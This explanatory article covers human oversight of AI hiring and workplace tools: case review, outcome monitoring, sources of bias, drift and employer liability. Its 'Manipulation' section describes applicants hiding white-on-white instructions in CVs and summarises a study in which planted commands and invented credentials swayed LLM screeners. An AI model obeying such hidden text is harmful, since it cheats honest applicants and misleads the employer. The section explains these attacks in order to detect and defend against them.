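# Human oversight of AI outputs in employment: monitoring for unintended and illegal consequences

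## What does a person who oversees an AI tool at work do?

Human oversight of AI in employment means that people check what software produces about job applicants and workers, and can change what the employer does as a result. The software scores CVs, marks interviews, times tasks, fills rotas and sometimes recommends whom to discipline or dismiss. It counts as an automated decision system when its output decides or helps decide something about a person. The output may be a score, ranking, classification, recommendation or completed action.

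The checking takes two forms, which people often confuse. In case review, someone looks at one output about one applicant or worker and either accepts it or overrides it by deciding differently. In outcome monitoring, someone measures the tool's results over many people to look for patterns that can't be seen in a single file. A recruiter who reads a low-scoring CV and invites the applicant to interview anyway is doing case review. An analyst who finds that a tool passed 60% of the men and 40% of the women who applied for the same job is doing outcome monitoring, which may not require reading any CVs.

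Overseeing an AI tool at work involves four parties. The vendor makes or sells the tool (the "provider" in the EU AI Act). The employer uses it on applicants or staff (the "deployer" in the Act). The reviewer, often a recruiter or line manager, checks an output before or after it takes effect. The affected person is the worker or applicant the output is about.

### The tools and their outputs

| Tool | What it works from | Output |
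|---|---|---|
| CV screening | CVs and application forms | A score, a ranking or a filtered list |
| Games and psychometric tests | How the applicant plays or answers | A "fit" score, or "recommend" and "do not recommend" |
| Scored interviews | Written answers, transcripts, video | Competence scores, sometimes a predicted personality type |
| Productivity tracking | Work time, speed, location, tone of calls and emails | A record or rating of the worker's activity |
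| Scheduling and task allocation | Shifts, tasks and clients to cover | A rota, a task list, an assigned client |
| Performance evaluation | Data on past work | Targets, a leaderboard, a proposed reward or sanction |
| Hiring agents | A job description and the recruiter's notes | A candidate list, messages, pre-screening results |

Most hiring tools are used before the applicant meets anybody. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired* (2026). In its *Key findings* from that work, the ICO reported that employers used the tools mainly for jobs that draw very many applicants and for graduate or early-career jobs, where CVs show little experience.

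The OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses of algorithmic management for people already in a job, from allocating schedules to sanctioning poor performance. These tools affect pay less directly. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes employers using surveillance data in decisions about salaries, promotion and whom to keep.

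The newest tools are agents, AI systems that carry out a chain of steps on their own. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant went to a handful of pilot customers in October 2024 and became generally available in September 2025. According to ERE Weekly, it turns a job description into a list of qualifications, finds matching profiles and helps recruiters write to those people. It can also answer candidates' questions after hours and pre-screen applicants, according to HR Brew's *LinkedIn launches new AI assistant for hiring* (2024). The trade site Onrec, in *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026), distinguishes drafting a message from deciding who gets it. Choosing the recipients is a selection decision, even though nobody has applied yet, and a recruiter who checks only the wording will not review that choice.

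The reviewer also has time to think when a recommendation needs a signature before it takes effect. But if someone checks only after a rota is published or a message about a job is sent, the worker has already lost the shift, or the overlooked candidate hasn't heard of the job.

### How many employers use them

The most useful recent American figures come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. Of these, 39% worked in organisations that used AI in HR, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. AI use in HR was more common in large organisations, at 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees against 33% of those with fewer than 100. The figures are approximate because SHRM drew respondents from its own panel and did not weight their answers, but the sample includes many organisations that use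 no AI at all.

Other estimates are much higher. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, cite a figure of over 90% of US employers, but it covers any algorithm that screens or ranks applicants. Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and put the use of AI interviews alone at 52%, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026).

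The OECD surveyed over 6,000 managers in six countries about tools for managing existing staff. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The survey defined these tools broadly, including software without AI. Tools for sanctioning poor performance were far less common, at 14% across all six countries.

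There is no good estimate of how many employers let a tool reject people without review. In Resume Genius's 2026 survey, 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said that it screened some out by rules people had set, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* drew on a March 2026 online poll of 1,000 US human-resources employees, 65% of whom said that AI automatically rejected applicants before a human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*. In a British survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% automated rejections entirely, according to *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the 2026 report by the ICO, the UK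 regulator.

A range from 6% to 65% is too wide to be sampling error. The polls asked different questions, and a filter that drops applicants without a work permit may count as automatic rejection in one poll and as a human rule in another. Respondents may also misjudge their own practice. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence they supplied indicated that the tools were making them. These employers volunteered, so they were not a random sample, but if the mistake is common, the lower survey figures are probably too low.

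### One application, from job criteria to rejection

The records of pymetrics, a vendor of game-based tests, give an unusually full view of how its system works. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its data on 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

A person can start overseeing a hiring tool before anyone applies, when a hiring manager sets the job's requirements, now often with a chatbot's help. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals, who believed that they kept the final say while generative AI was helping to define job qualifications and write interview rubrics. At pymetrics, the criteria came from current employees. The employer picked at least 50 people in the role, and the vendor trained a model to distinguish the way they played a set of online games from the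 way random people in its database did. The person overseeing the tool can ask whether the listed qualifications are necessary, or whether the chosen employees are the right ones to copy, and a correction at this stage changes every later score.

Some employers begin the application with yes-or-no questions, which recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. Answering "no" ends the application. The useful human check is to review each question before it goes live.

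The applicant then plays 12 or 16 games, and the model turns the play into a score between 0 and 1. pymetrics stored the results and reused them if the same person applied for another of its positions within 330 days, so one poor performance could affect several applications. A reviewer could intervene by offering a new test or another form of assessment.

In the study, a score above the cut-off of 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications fell below it. The vendor, pymetrics, chose this cut-off, used it in its own published results and advised the researchers to do the same. Employers chose what to do with it, and some preferred a red, yellow and green display while others preferred five tiers. Recruiters have more say with other tools, and the ICO found some setting the weights behind fit scores. A reviewer who wants to know why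 a candidate failed may therefore have to ask the vendor about the cut-off and the employer's own HR department about its consequences. Someone at the employer can also move the cut-off or look at the candidates just below it.

Most case review is supposed to happen at the recruiter's list. The average position drew 2,404 applications, about 1,000 of them below the cut-off. Reading those 1,000 at three minutes each would take fifty hours. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues assume that employers rejected applicants marked "do not recommend". They also cite earlier work on smaller pools, in which applicants ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. The number of applications seems to matter a good deal to whether anyone overrides a low score.

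In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager can see each candidate's colour rating and all of their answers. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but in practice starts with the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping, meaning that the manager approves the tool's output without examining it and the human review doesn't change the result.

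An AI system may interview the remaining candidates and score their answers. Greenhouse urges employers to add a "human review checkpoint", where a recruiter reviews the scores before anyone advances or is rejected, Human Resources Director reported. The checkpoint is more useful if the recruiter also reads the answers and the CV, as in the regulator's example of a process with real human involvement.

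The last chance for a person to intervene comes after the rejection. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that in Britain, an applicant rejected by software with no real human involvement can contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. To use that right, the applicant has to know that software made the decision.

### In, on and out of the loop

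Engineers use three terms for how closely a person takes part in a system's decisions, which *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) takes from earlier work by Methnani and colleagues. A human in the loop takes part in every decision, which in employment usually means approving each one. A human on the loop supervises the system while it runs and steps in when needed. A human out of the loop does not control the system while it runs.

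Kaya and Bogers use Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, as an example of a human in the loop. Its recruiters see a list of recommended candidates for each job, but they can ignore it and search more than 180,000 CVs themselves, and they decide whom to contact. On average, they view about 106 CVs and contact 23 people per job. A recruiter is on the loop when they let an agent search and pre-screen candidates and check on it occasionally. Humans are out of the loop when a kill question or a score below the cut-off triggers an automatic rejection.

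One hiring round can contain all of these. The manager in the British case study was in the loop for the green candidates and, in effect, out of it for the red ones. Designers of collision-detection systems leave people out of the loop because people react too slowly, whereas employers do it because they receive so many applications that having people review them all would cost too much.

### What case review and outcome monitoring can find

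Case review works best for errors that are visible in one person's file. For example, the software may have missed a qualification, mistranscribed an interview answer, or marked a worker as slow during a week of sick leave. To catch these errors, the reviewer needs the underlying material, some knowledge of the job, and the authority to override the software. Even then, the reviewer may follow the recommendation instead of examining the evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A small disadvantage spread over thousands of decisions is also nearly impossible to see in any single case, because each score looks defensible by itself.

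Outcome monitoring starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's members who pass a given stage. Dividing one group's rate by that of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. Under the American four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above that threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of those they could test, even after correcting for the number of tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, and so can look even-handed on average.

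These checks are most often for two wrongs that have legal names, and courts apply further tests before finding that either occurred.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability. An employer that sets a tool to reject every applicant over 55 is doing this.

Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A cut-off on a game score can do this even if nobody intended it and the tool never received data on anyone's race.

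A reviewer may find disparate treatment in a single file if the reason for the decision is written there. Disparate impact rarely shows unless someone compares selection rates across groups. That comparison needs data on race, sex or age, and only 40% of pymetrics applicants had reported their race. Similar selection rates also do not prove that any particular rejection was right. The ICO found only a few employers that regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias. As a modest step, Onrec suggests checking a sample of the candidates the system did not select, which draws on both file review and counting.

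### Who can see what

A person's position determines what they can check. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, a city employment agency that used a vendor's platform, TalentClue, to find candidates and draw up shortlists for companies. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

The vendor knew how the platform matched and ranked people, but the agency, which stood in the employer's position, did not. The vendor did not share that information with the auditor either. The agency's analysts chose the keywords and filters and could judge the profiles that came back, but even a careful analyst had no way to judge whom the search had missed. Nobody recorded which profiles the search had left out or why an analyst picked one person over another, and the agency did not systematically track what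 happened after it sent a shortlist.

The auditor, who had five years of data, found that men and women fared about equally overall, but that for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at only 0.786 times the men's rate. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the data at all, which nobody could have discovered by reading profiles, however carefully.

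Vendors cannot compare groups without demographic data, and employers decided whether one vendor, pymetrics, could collect it. Among managers who use these tools on staff, 27% told the OECD that they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong.

The applicant or worker has the least information about how an AI tool behaves. The ICO found that candidates generally knew they were dealing with an automated tool, but most of the privacy notices it reviewed were too general to explain what the tool did with their information. A rejected applicant knows only her own result. Brookings points out that she would often need hiring data on many other candidates to prove in court that an algorithm discriminated, and the employer and the vendor hold that data.

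## What can go wrong that monitoring is meant to catch?

An AI tool can produce unfair or illegal results even when nobody intended them and the software works as designed. The cause may be the records the vendor trained it on, the measure the employer chose, or a change after the tool went live. Whoever oversees the tool needs to know these causes, because some can be detected in a single file and others only in the results for many people.

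### Biased records

Many selection tools learn from examples. A developer gives the software past applications, each labelled with an outcome such as "hired" or "still here after two years", and the software finds which features go with the good outcomes. If managers used to prefer men, features common on men's CVs will be linked to good outcomes, and the software will score applicants with those features higher, even if nobody writes a rule about sex.

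Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known case. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the company had worked since 2014 on software that rated applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on a decade of CVs, most of them from men. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025), the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women colleges. Reuters reported that Amazon's engineers neutralised those terms but could not rule out that the software would sort men from women in another way, and the company dropped the project. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

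The word "women's" on a CV has no bearing on whether someone can write software, but it lowered the score because it was rare in the CVs the tool had learned to rate highly. A recruiter reading a CV that mentioned a women's chess club would have seen a middling rating and had little reason to connect the two.

The label can also cause trouble even when the records are accurate. Webster gives the example of an employer that defines a good hire as one who stays a long time, which disadvantages any group whose members have historically had shorter tenures, however well they worked. Once a tool is choosing the new hires, their records become the next round of training data, while the people it rejected never get the chance to show that the rejection was wrong.

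### Proxies

Deleting the column for sex or race does not cure this, because other features, called proxies, stand in for it. Webster names postcodes, universities and use of language as common proxies. Suppose 80% of the applicants from one postcode are Black, compared with 10% from the next. If a tool takes five points off applicants from the first postcode because the employer hired few people from there in the past, most of those who lose points are Black, even though the tool has no data on race.

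Employment gaps work in a similar way. People leave work to have children, recover from an illness or care for a parent, so a tool that rewards unbroken employment will tend to mark down women and disabled people. Language models do not voice this prejudice when asked. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 43,200 responses from ten models to statements on six workplace topics in twelve languages. Every model leaned towards the view that candidates with gaps are equally capable, and favoured older workers over younger ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models were giving opinions, not scoring CVs. Even a simple tool that only adds up months of experience will penalise gaps.

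Memberships and awards can also reveal a lot about an applicant. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, note that applicants often reveal their background through organisations such as a society for Black engineers, and that some remove these entries to avoid discrimination. They also cite an experiment by Glazko and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 ranked a CV with disability-related awards lower than an otherwise identical CV without them. An award should help an applicant, so the mention of disability most likely caused the lower ranking.

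Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six language models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, with a randomly assigned gender in each prompt. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the gender with 81% accuracy. Real CVs may be harder to classify, but an employer that hides names from its tool cannot assume that this also hides applicants' sex.

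In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue that removing every signal of gender or race from a CV is infeasible and sometimes unwise, because the same words may describe achievements that matter for the job. The person overseeing the tool must therefore judge whether a feature is relevant enough to keep even though it may reveal an applicant's gender or race. They can do this for a single CV if the tool lists its reasons, but many tools give only a score.

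### Bias in language models

A general-purpose language model learns mostly from text unrelated to the employer, so it can introduce associations about names and groups into hiring even at a company with no record of discrimination. Researchers usually look for these associations with a name-swap test, in which they submit the same CV under different names and compare the results.

Wilson and Caliskan published the best-known early test in 2024. They took 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and gave each CV names strongly associated with Black or white men or women. Three language models turned each document into a list of numbers, which the researchers used to measure how closely each CV matched each job. They then compared how often each group's names appeared in the top 10% of matches. White-associated names appeared more often in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names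 in 8.6%. Men's names appeared more often in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names never appeared more often than white men's, a result that separate tests for race and sex would have understated.

These are shares of tests, so they show how often one group did better but not by how much. The models tested are also now old.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles each, created for real American job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in name, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone screen. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white-associated names by 2.12 percentage points. The gap was 1.6 points in the field experiment with real employers on which the study's design was based. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no significant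 gap. Most of the later models also favoured women over men.

Salary estimates collected by Keita and colleagues suggest that the old bias against women has neither disappeared nor reversed. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five models for a salary, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male version had the higher average salary estimate, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. The gap was $899 for GPT-4o mini as an ordinary recruiter.

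The male and female versions of the CVs also differed in wording. The men's used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in those terms. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A good part of the gap therefore came from the wording, which an applicant can change if she knows that it matters.

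A model may thus favour women when it decides whom to interview and disadvantage them when it suggests their pay. It may also do both within a single task. Bot Mutiny reports that in the experiment with 35,280 CVs, the average gap in screening scores was near zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. Asking the model to be unbiased does not reliably fix this. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which such simple instructions failed once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

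An employer cannot infer from the published tests whether its tool will favour any group, or which one. The employer has to test the tool for each kind of job and output, with the prompt it uses in practice.

### Stereotypes that a model forms by itself

Name-swap tests check for associations that a model already has. Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago tested whether a model could acquire new ones while it was hiring. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), they adapted a game that psychologists had used to study how people form stereotypes.

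Each model played a consultant helping the mayor of a fictional city fill jobs. The 20 occupations, which included doctors, lawyers, child-care aides and janitors, fell into four categories according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. In each of 40 rounds, one job fell vacant and four candidates applied, one from each of four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model was instructed to make as many good hires as possible. It picked one candidate and was then told whether the hire had succeeded. It was not told that every candidate had the same 90% chance of success in every job.

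The researchers measured segregation with what they call the stratification index. For each group, they took the shares of its hires that went to the four job categories and calculated the entropy of those shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The index is the entropy of a perfectly even spread, which is 2 for four categories, minus the average entropy across the groups:

SI = 2 − average entropy of the groups' job shares

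A score of 0 means every group's hires are spread evenly over the categories, and a score of 2 means each group is confined to a single category. Random choices scored about 0.25 rather than 0 because ten or so hires per group rarely divide evenly. For comparison, 200 American adults who played the same version online scored 0.84. The models averaged 1.39, about 65% higher, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83.

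If each group had one favoured category and its remaining hires were spread evenly across the other three, a score of 0.84 would mean that about 75% of its hires went to the favoured category. A score of 1.39 would mean about 90%, and 1.83 about 98%.

The models showed no such preferences at the start. When Wu and colleagues gave several of them single vacancies with no history, the scores stayed below the random baseline. The pattern came from the early rounds. If the first Aima doctor happened to fail, a model tended to stop choosing Aima doctors, so it missed the later successes that would have offset the early failure. Psychologists describe this as exploring too little, which means sticking with what has worked so far and so learning nothing about the alternatives.

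Yildirim (2026) reports in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* that researchers tested 15 models and found that newer and larger models produced more biased results than others in the same family. The newest models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*. Wu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model draws more precise conclusions from past outcomes, including meaningless outcomes.

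The models were also poor at finding real differences between groups. In another version, each group was best at one category of job, with a 90% success rate there and 75% to 85% elsewhere. After 40 rounds, the two models tested could name the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Another 40 rounds did not help.

Telling the models to be fair had a limited effect. Giving them relevant facts about individuals helped more. In a version about resettling refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education cut the average score by 0.70, whereas adding hair colour and tattoo shape cut it by 0.42. The most effective change was a bonus for choosing members of groups that had held few jobs of that type, which brought most models below the random baseline. But Wu and colleagues found that the bonus reduces the number of successful hires when the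 groups really differ. An employer would also have to ask whether the law allows it to choose people by ethnicity before adopting the bonus.

The effect should be weaker in real hiring than in the game. A CV contains far more than an ethnic label, and a company may wait a year to find out whether a hire was any good. Many screening tools never receive that information. The risk is greater for an agent that remembers which candidates a recruiter accepted last week, because it gets quick feedback from a small number of people. A test before purchase would not find this kind of bias, because the bias would not exist yet.

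### Scores that are unstable or measure the wrong thing

A tool can treat every group alike and still perform its task poorly. A random number generator, for example, would pass most bias tests. Webster calls this the "illusion of neutrality" and found that some models that appeared unbiased relied on superficial keyword matching.

A useful score has to be reliable, giving roughly the same result each time for the same input, and valid, measuring what the employer thinks it measures. To test reliability, Webster submitted the same CVs to eight AI platforms three times, each time in a fresh chat. The variation in a CV's score ranged from almost 0% to 29.5%, depending on the model.

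*Fairness Is Not Enough* converts such results into a margin of error with a standard formula:

standard error = SD × √(1 − ICC)

Here SD is the spread of scores across candidates, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how well repeated scores agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the SD is 15 points and the ICC is 0.90, which counts as excellent, the standard error is 4.7 points. With a cut-off of 70, a recruiter would reject a candidate who scored 68 and interview one who scored 72, although the tool cannot reliably tell them apart.

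Irrelevant changes can also affect a score. Webster cites an audit by Rhea and colleagues in which two commercial products that predict personality, Humantic AI and Crystal, gave substantially different results when only the CV's file format changed. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four language models compared pairs of CVs, and all picked the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) proposes counting how often the preferred candidate in a pair changes when the presentation of the CVs changes but the qualifications do not. A changed preference shows that layout or phrasing decided the choice, but it is not always an error, because it may correct a choice that was wrong to begin with.

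Validity is harder to establish. *Inhuman Resources* describes the clearest failure. In an MIT Technology Review investigation, the interview tools MyInterview and Curious Thing gave high marks for English to mock candidates who spoke German. Anyone who listened to the recording would have noticed. Mistakes in judging ordinary CVs are harder to spot, so researchers construct pairs in which one candidate is plainly better qualified. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of such pairs, while two Llama models struggled to tell the candidates apart. The models did worse when the CVs were more alike, and an employer with hundreds of similar applicants will have many such pairs.

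A bad score does more damage when several employers rely on it. Stanford HAI reports that, in the pymetrics data, people who applied for several jobs through the same vendor were more likely to be rejected for all of them than if the employers had decided independently. The lead plaintiff in the class action against the software vendor Workday complains of a long run of such rejections, each of which looks ordinary to the employer involved.

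In the Houston teachers' case, the school district used scores that the teachers could not check when deciding whom to dismiss. The scores came from EVAAS, a "value-added" system made by the software company SAS. EVAAS compares pupils' progress in tests with the progress a statistical model predicts, and a teacher whose pupils fell short got a low score. SAS treated its method as a trade secret. The teachers could not get the data and code they needed to recalculate their scores, and an expert working for them could not reproduce the results.

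Correcting a mistake was nearly impossible too. The district told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying for the whole analysis again, and that this could alter everybody else's scores. A head teacher could have watched a lesson and disagreed with the rating, but nobody at the school could have checked the calculation. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that this denied them due process. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that the teachers could not verify.

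### Numbers without their context

Productivity software has the opposite problem when its figures are correct but leave out the reason for them. The standard example is an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, where the company dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. In 2019, The Verge reported on a letter about the dismissals from Amazon's lawyer to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles disputes over workers' organising rights. According to the letter, the system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. It also tracked "time off task", the gaps between scans.

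Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process. For example, a supervisor who knows that a conveyor belt broke down can cancel the warning. But this protects a worker only if the supervisor learns the reason in time and acts on it. Amazon's reply did not establish how often that happened, which a count of overrides would have shown.

A fixed output target can penalise workers for taking leave. If two workers each complete 100 tasks a week and the target is 1,200 for a 13-week quarter, the one who works throughout completes 1,300 and meets it. The other takes four weeks of parental leave, completes 900 and gets a warning. Dividing each worker's total by the number of weeks worked removes this error.

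Software that tracks time off task can put disabled workers at a disadvantage. Someone with diabetes may need to stop to check their blood sugar, and someone with a bowel condition may need the toilet more often. The software records both as time off task. If the employer has agreed to extra breaks but nobody has entered them in the tracking system, the worker will appear slow every day. Ranking workers makes this worse, because an employer that warns the bottom 5% each month will always warn somebody, and will tend to warn the same people.

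In a lawsuit filed in 2026, Meta employees allege that the company tracked their keystrokes, computer activity and use of AI, and used the resulting productivity scores to decide whom to lay off, according to Tech Brew. People on medical or parental leave could not build up such scores. Yildirim reports that the lawsuit also alleges bias against employees with disabilities. These are allegations, but activity scores could plausibly disadvantage these groups, which is reason enough for any employer with activity data to check.

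One informed person can often catch this failure in a single case. But the line manager who sees the warning may not know about the medical condition, which the worker may have disclosed only to HR.

### Tools that disabled applicants cannot use on equal terms

Any assessment measures ability indirectly, through something like a mouse, microphone, camera or timer. If a disability interferes with that measurement, the score falls even if the ability being tested is intact. A timed game can record a tremor as poor attention, and an interview tool that transcribes speech can garble a deaf applicant's good answer before it is scored.

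In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit, the accounting software company where she worked. According to the complaint, Intuit had her take an automated video interview on HireVue's platform and refused her request for human captioning. She did not get the promotion and received feedback to practise "active listening". Both companies denied the accusation, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment for the role. If that is right, the AI scoring was not at fault, but the complaint about captioning remains.

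Group statistics are a poor guide to whether a tool disadvantages disabled applicants. Many disabled applicants do not disclose their disability, and those who do have very different needs, so an average that includes people with asthma can hide a blind applicant's difficulty with a game-based test. Applicants who give up halfway have no score, so a selection rate that counts only those who finished will miss them. Complaints, requests for adjustments and unfinished tests are better evidence. So is a trial with disabled users before the tool goes live, since an applicant who fails may never know that the test's format was the reason.

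### Manipulation

Applicants can also exploit a screening tool. The simplest trick is to add white text on a white background, which a person can't see but the software still extracts. The hidden text may repeat keywords from the job advert or include an instruction to recommend the candidate. Such an instruction can work because a language model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text and does not always distinguish between them.

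The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, around 10% of those it scanned with AI. This figure includes only the cases it detected, and it is unknown how many applicants benefited from hiding text.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested whether such additions can work. In the recruitment test, they set requirements for education, experience and skills. The best candidate met all three and every other candidate met exactly two, so the best choice was clear but only by a small margin. The researchers then altered one of the weaker CVs by adding a command to select that candidate, a false recommendation from a chief executive, a competing job offer from Google or an invented degree from MIT. Across recruitment, shopping and the review of scientific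 papers, the models often chose the altered option, even though they could identify the best one without the additions.

Software can check a CV for hidden text by comparing what a person sees on the page with what the tool extracted, and any difference is a warning. A false claim, such as a made-up degree, appears in both versions, so somebody has to verify it. A reviewer who reads the top-ranked CVs may well notice one that doesn't deserve its place, but will not see the stronger candidate it pushed off the list.

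### Drift

A tool that worked well when the employer bought it can get worse even if its settings stay the same. This is called drift, and one cause is a change in how people apply. If most applicants start using a chatbot to match their CVs to the advert, a score for how well the two match will no longer distinguish between them. Drift can also happen because the job changes. A model trained on data about telephone salespeople may be a poor guide to applicants once the team sells by online chat.

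The least visible change is in the model itself. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, GPT-4o mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini (2026) had no significant gap. An employer that had adjusted its results to offset the first bias would have made the second one worse. Model size also matters. Of two Llama models Meta released in 2024, the smaller had the largest preference for Black names in the study, and the larger had no significant gap.

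A cut-off score set for one model does not carry over to another. In *Can AI Judge You?*, the same score on a scale from 0 to 100 meant different things for different models, so a pass mark of 70 may let through a very different set of people after a model update. The recruiter would see scores in the usual format and might blame a shorter shortlist on a weak month for applications. Finding the cause requires knowing which version of the model produced each score, which perhaps only the vendor knows.

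### Which failures show up in a single case

| Failure | Can one case reveal it? | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased training records | Rarely, because the low score looks like any other | Selection rates by group, the make-up of the training data, the definition of a good hire |
| Proxies | Sometimes, if the tool lists its reasons | Selection rates by group, scores with the suspect feature removed or swapped |
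| Bias in a language model | No, unless someone reruns the CV under another name | Name-swap tests for each job and each type of output |
| Stereotypes formed in use | No | Recommendations by group and job over time, compared with the tool's first weeks |
| Unstable scores | Yes, if someone submits the same file again | Repeat scores, and scores after a change of order, layout or file format |
| Invalid scores | Sometimes, if the answers or work plainly contradict the score | Test pairs with a known better candidate, later job performance |
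| Metrics without context | Yes, if the reviewer knows about the leave, illness or breakdown | Warnings and dismissals set against leave and adjustment records, the number of overrides |
| Inaccessible tools | Yes, if the applicant reports the problem and someone listens | Unfinished tests, requests for adjustments and refusals, trials with disabled users |
| Manipulation | Often, if the reviewer reads the original CV and verifies its claims | Differences between visible and extracted text, results of qualification checks |
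| Drift | No | Scores and selection rates by date and model version, repeat scores for a fixed set of CVs |

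## When is an unintended result illegal, and who is liable?

A wrong output is illegal when it breaks a particular statute. Otherwise, in most of the United States, a private employer may reject an applicant for a bad reason or no reason, so an applicant whom a tool misjudges at random usually has no claim. The statutes that matter most for screening tools prohibit discrimination, and some apply even if nobody at the employer or the vendor meant to discriminate.

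### An age limit in the software

The clearest American case involved intentional discrimination. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to tutor students in China online. In May 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, sued the company under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that 200 qualified applicants lost the chance of a job. The EEOC said one woman found out when she reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview.

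iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000, or about $1,800 each if 200 people shared it equally. It also agreed to train staff and to invite the people it had allegedly rejected for their age in March and April 2020 to reapply, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The EEOC (2025) describes the recipients as applicants "automatically rejected due to age", but iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court decided who was right.

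Lawyers often call this the EEOC's first AI settlement, although a filter on date of birth doesn't require machine learning. If the allegation was correct, using the filter was disparate treatment. Anyone who opened the settings could have found the filter without comparing selection rates, but a recruiter who saw only the applicants who passed could not have.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

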